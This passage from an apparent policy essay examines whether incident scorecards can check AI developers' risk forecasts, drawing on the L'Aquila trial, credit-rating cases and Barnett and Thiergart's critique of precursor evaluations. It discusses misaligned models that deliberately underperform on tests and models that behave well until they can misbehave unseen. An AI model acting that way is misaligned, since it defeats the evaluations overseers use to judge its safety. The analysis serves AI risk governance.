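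Courts can also fall into the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch and colleagues give the example of L'Aquila, Italy, where an earthquake killed 309 people in 2009. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced two-year sentence for the official. If experts expect to face trial after every missed disaster, and never after a false alarm, their safe course is to warn constantly. The Australian court that ruled on S&P's CPDO ratings avoided this by asking whether a competent agency could reasonably have given the rating at the time. A law on AI risk reports should require courts to apply the same test.

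Outside scenarios and audits look like the most valuable of the six, because they can expose a bad forecast before a catastrophe happens. They are also the two that most need a capable, independent authority, which the developers can't provide themselves.

### Whether the small events come first

A scorecard built on minor incidents also assumes that minor incidents precede major ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that developers are not justified in relying on this assumption. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI. They criticize the practice of testing models for precursor capabilities, lesser skills that are expected to appear before dangerous ones, and treating the next stage of scaling as safe if the test finds none.

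They describe two ways for this to fail. The danger may follow the precursor so quickly that both appear between one test and the next. Or one underlying improvement may cause both at once, in which case more frequent testing won't help. They add that a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. In one benchmark of software attacks, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of vulnerability. With better supporting tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

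Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem worse for misaligned models than for human misuse. If a developer discovers a dangerous skill after training, it can still protect the public from human attackers by not releasing the model. But a misaligned model may cause harm just by being trained and used inside the company, and it might deliberately underperform in tests.

Their argument is about capabilities in tests, whereas the scorecard would count events in the world, but the argument still applies. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so an annual scorecard could easily miss a short gap. Publishing it every quarter would help with that, but not with a danger that arrives together with its warning sign.

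Defenders of routine scoring can reply that it exposes careless forecasters, which is useful even if no precursor comes before a catastrophe. Suppose a developer gives each of 20 independent events a 1% chance of happening within a year when the true chance is 10%. The probability that two or more happen in the first year is 61%, about 36 times the 1.7% probability if the developer's figure were right. Routine scoring could therefore give a regulator useful evidence of carelessness within a year, without waiting for a catastrophe.

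However, a good score is only weak evidence for a forecaster, while a bad score is strong evidence against one. If fewer than two events happen, the odds shift in the developer's favour by a factor of only about 2.5. The rating agencies had an excellent record on company defaults when they misjudged mortgage CDOs, so a good record on routine forecasts isn't enough to justify trust in forecasts of extreme events.

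The two sides disagree about how much the causes of small failures overlap with the causes of large ones. For accidents with poorly contained agents, the overlap seems substantial. The break-ins of 2026 happened before any catastrophe, involved the same kinds of weakness that a worse accident would involve, and led Anthropic to raise its grade. A scorecard would have recorded them, and developers that had forecast almost no incidents would have scored badly.

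A model that behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving would cause few minor incidents, and so would a safe model. A clean record would be about equally likely for either, so it would provide little or no evidence about which kind the developer had built.
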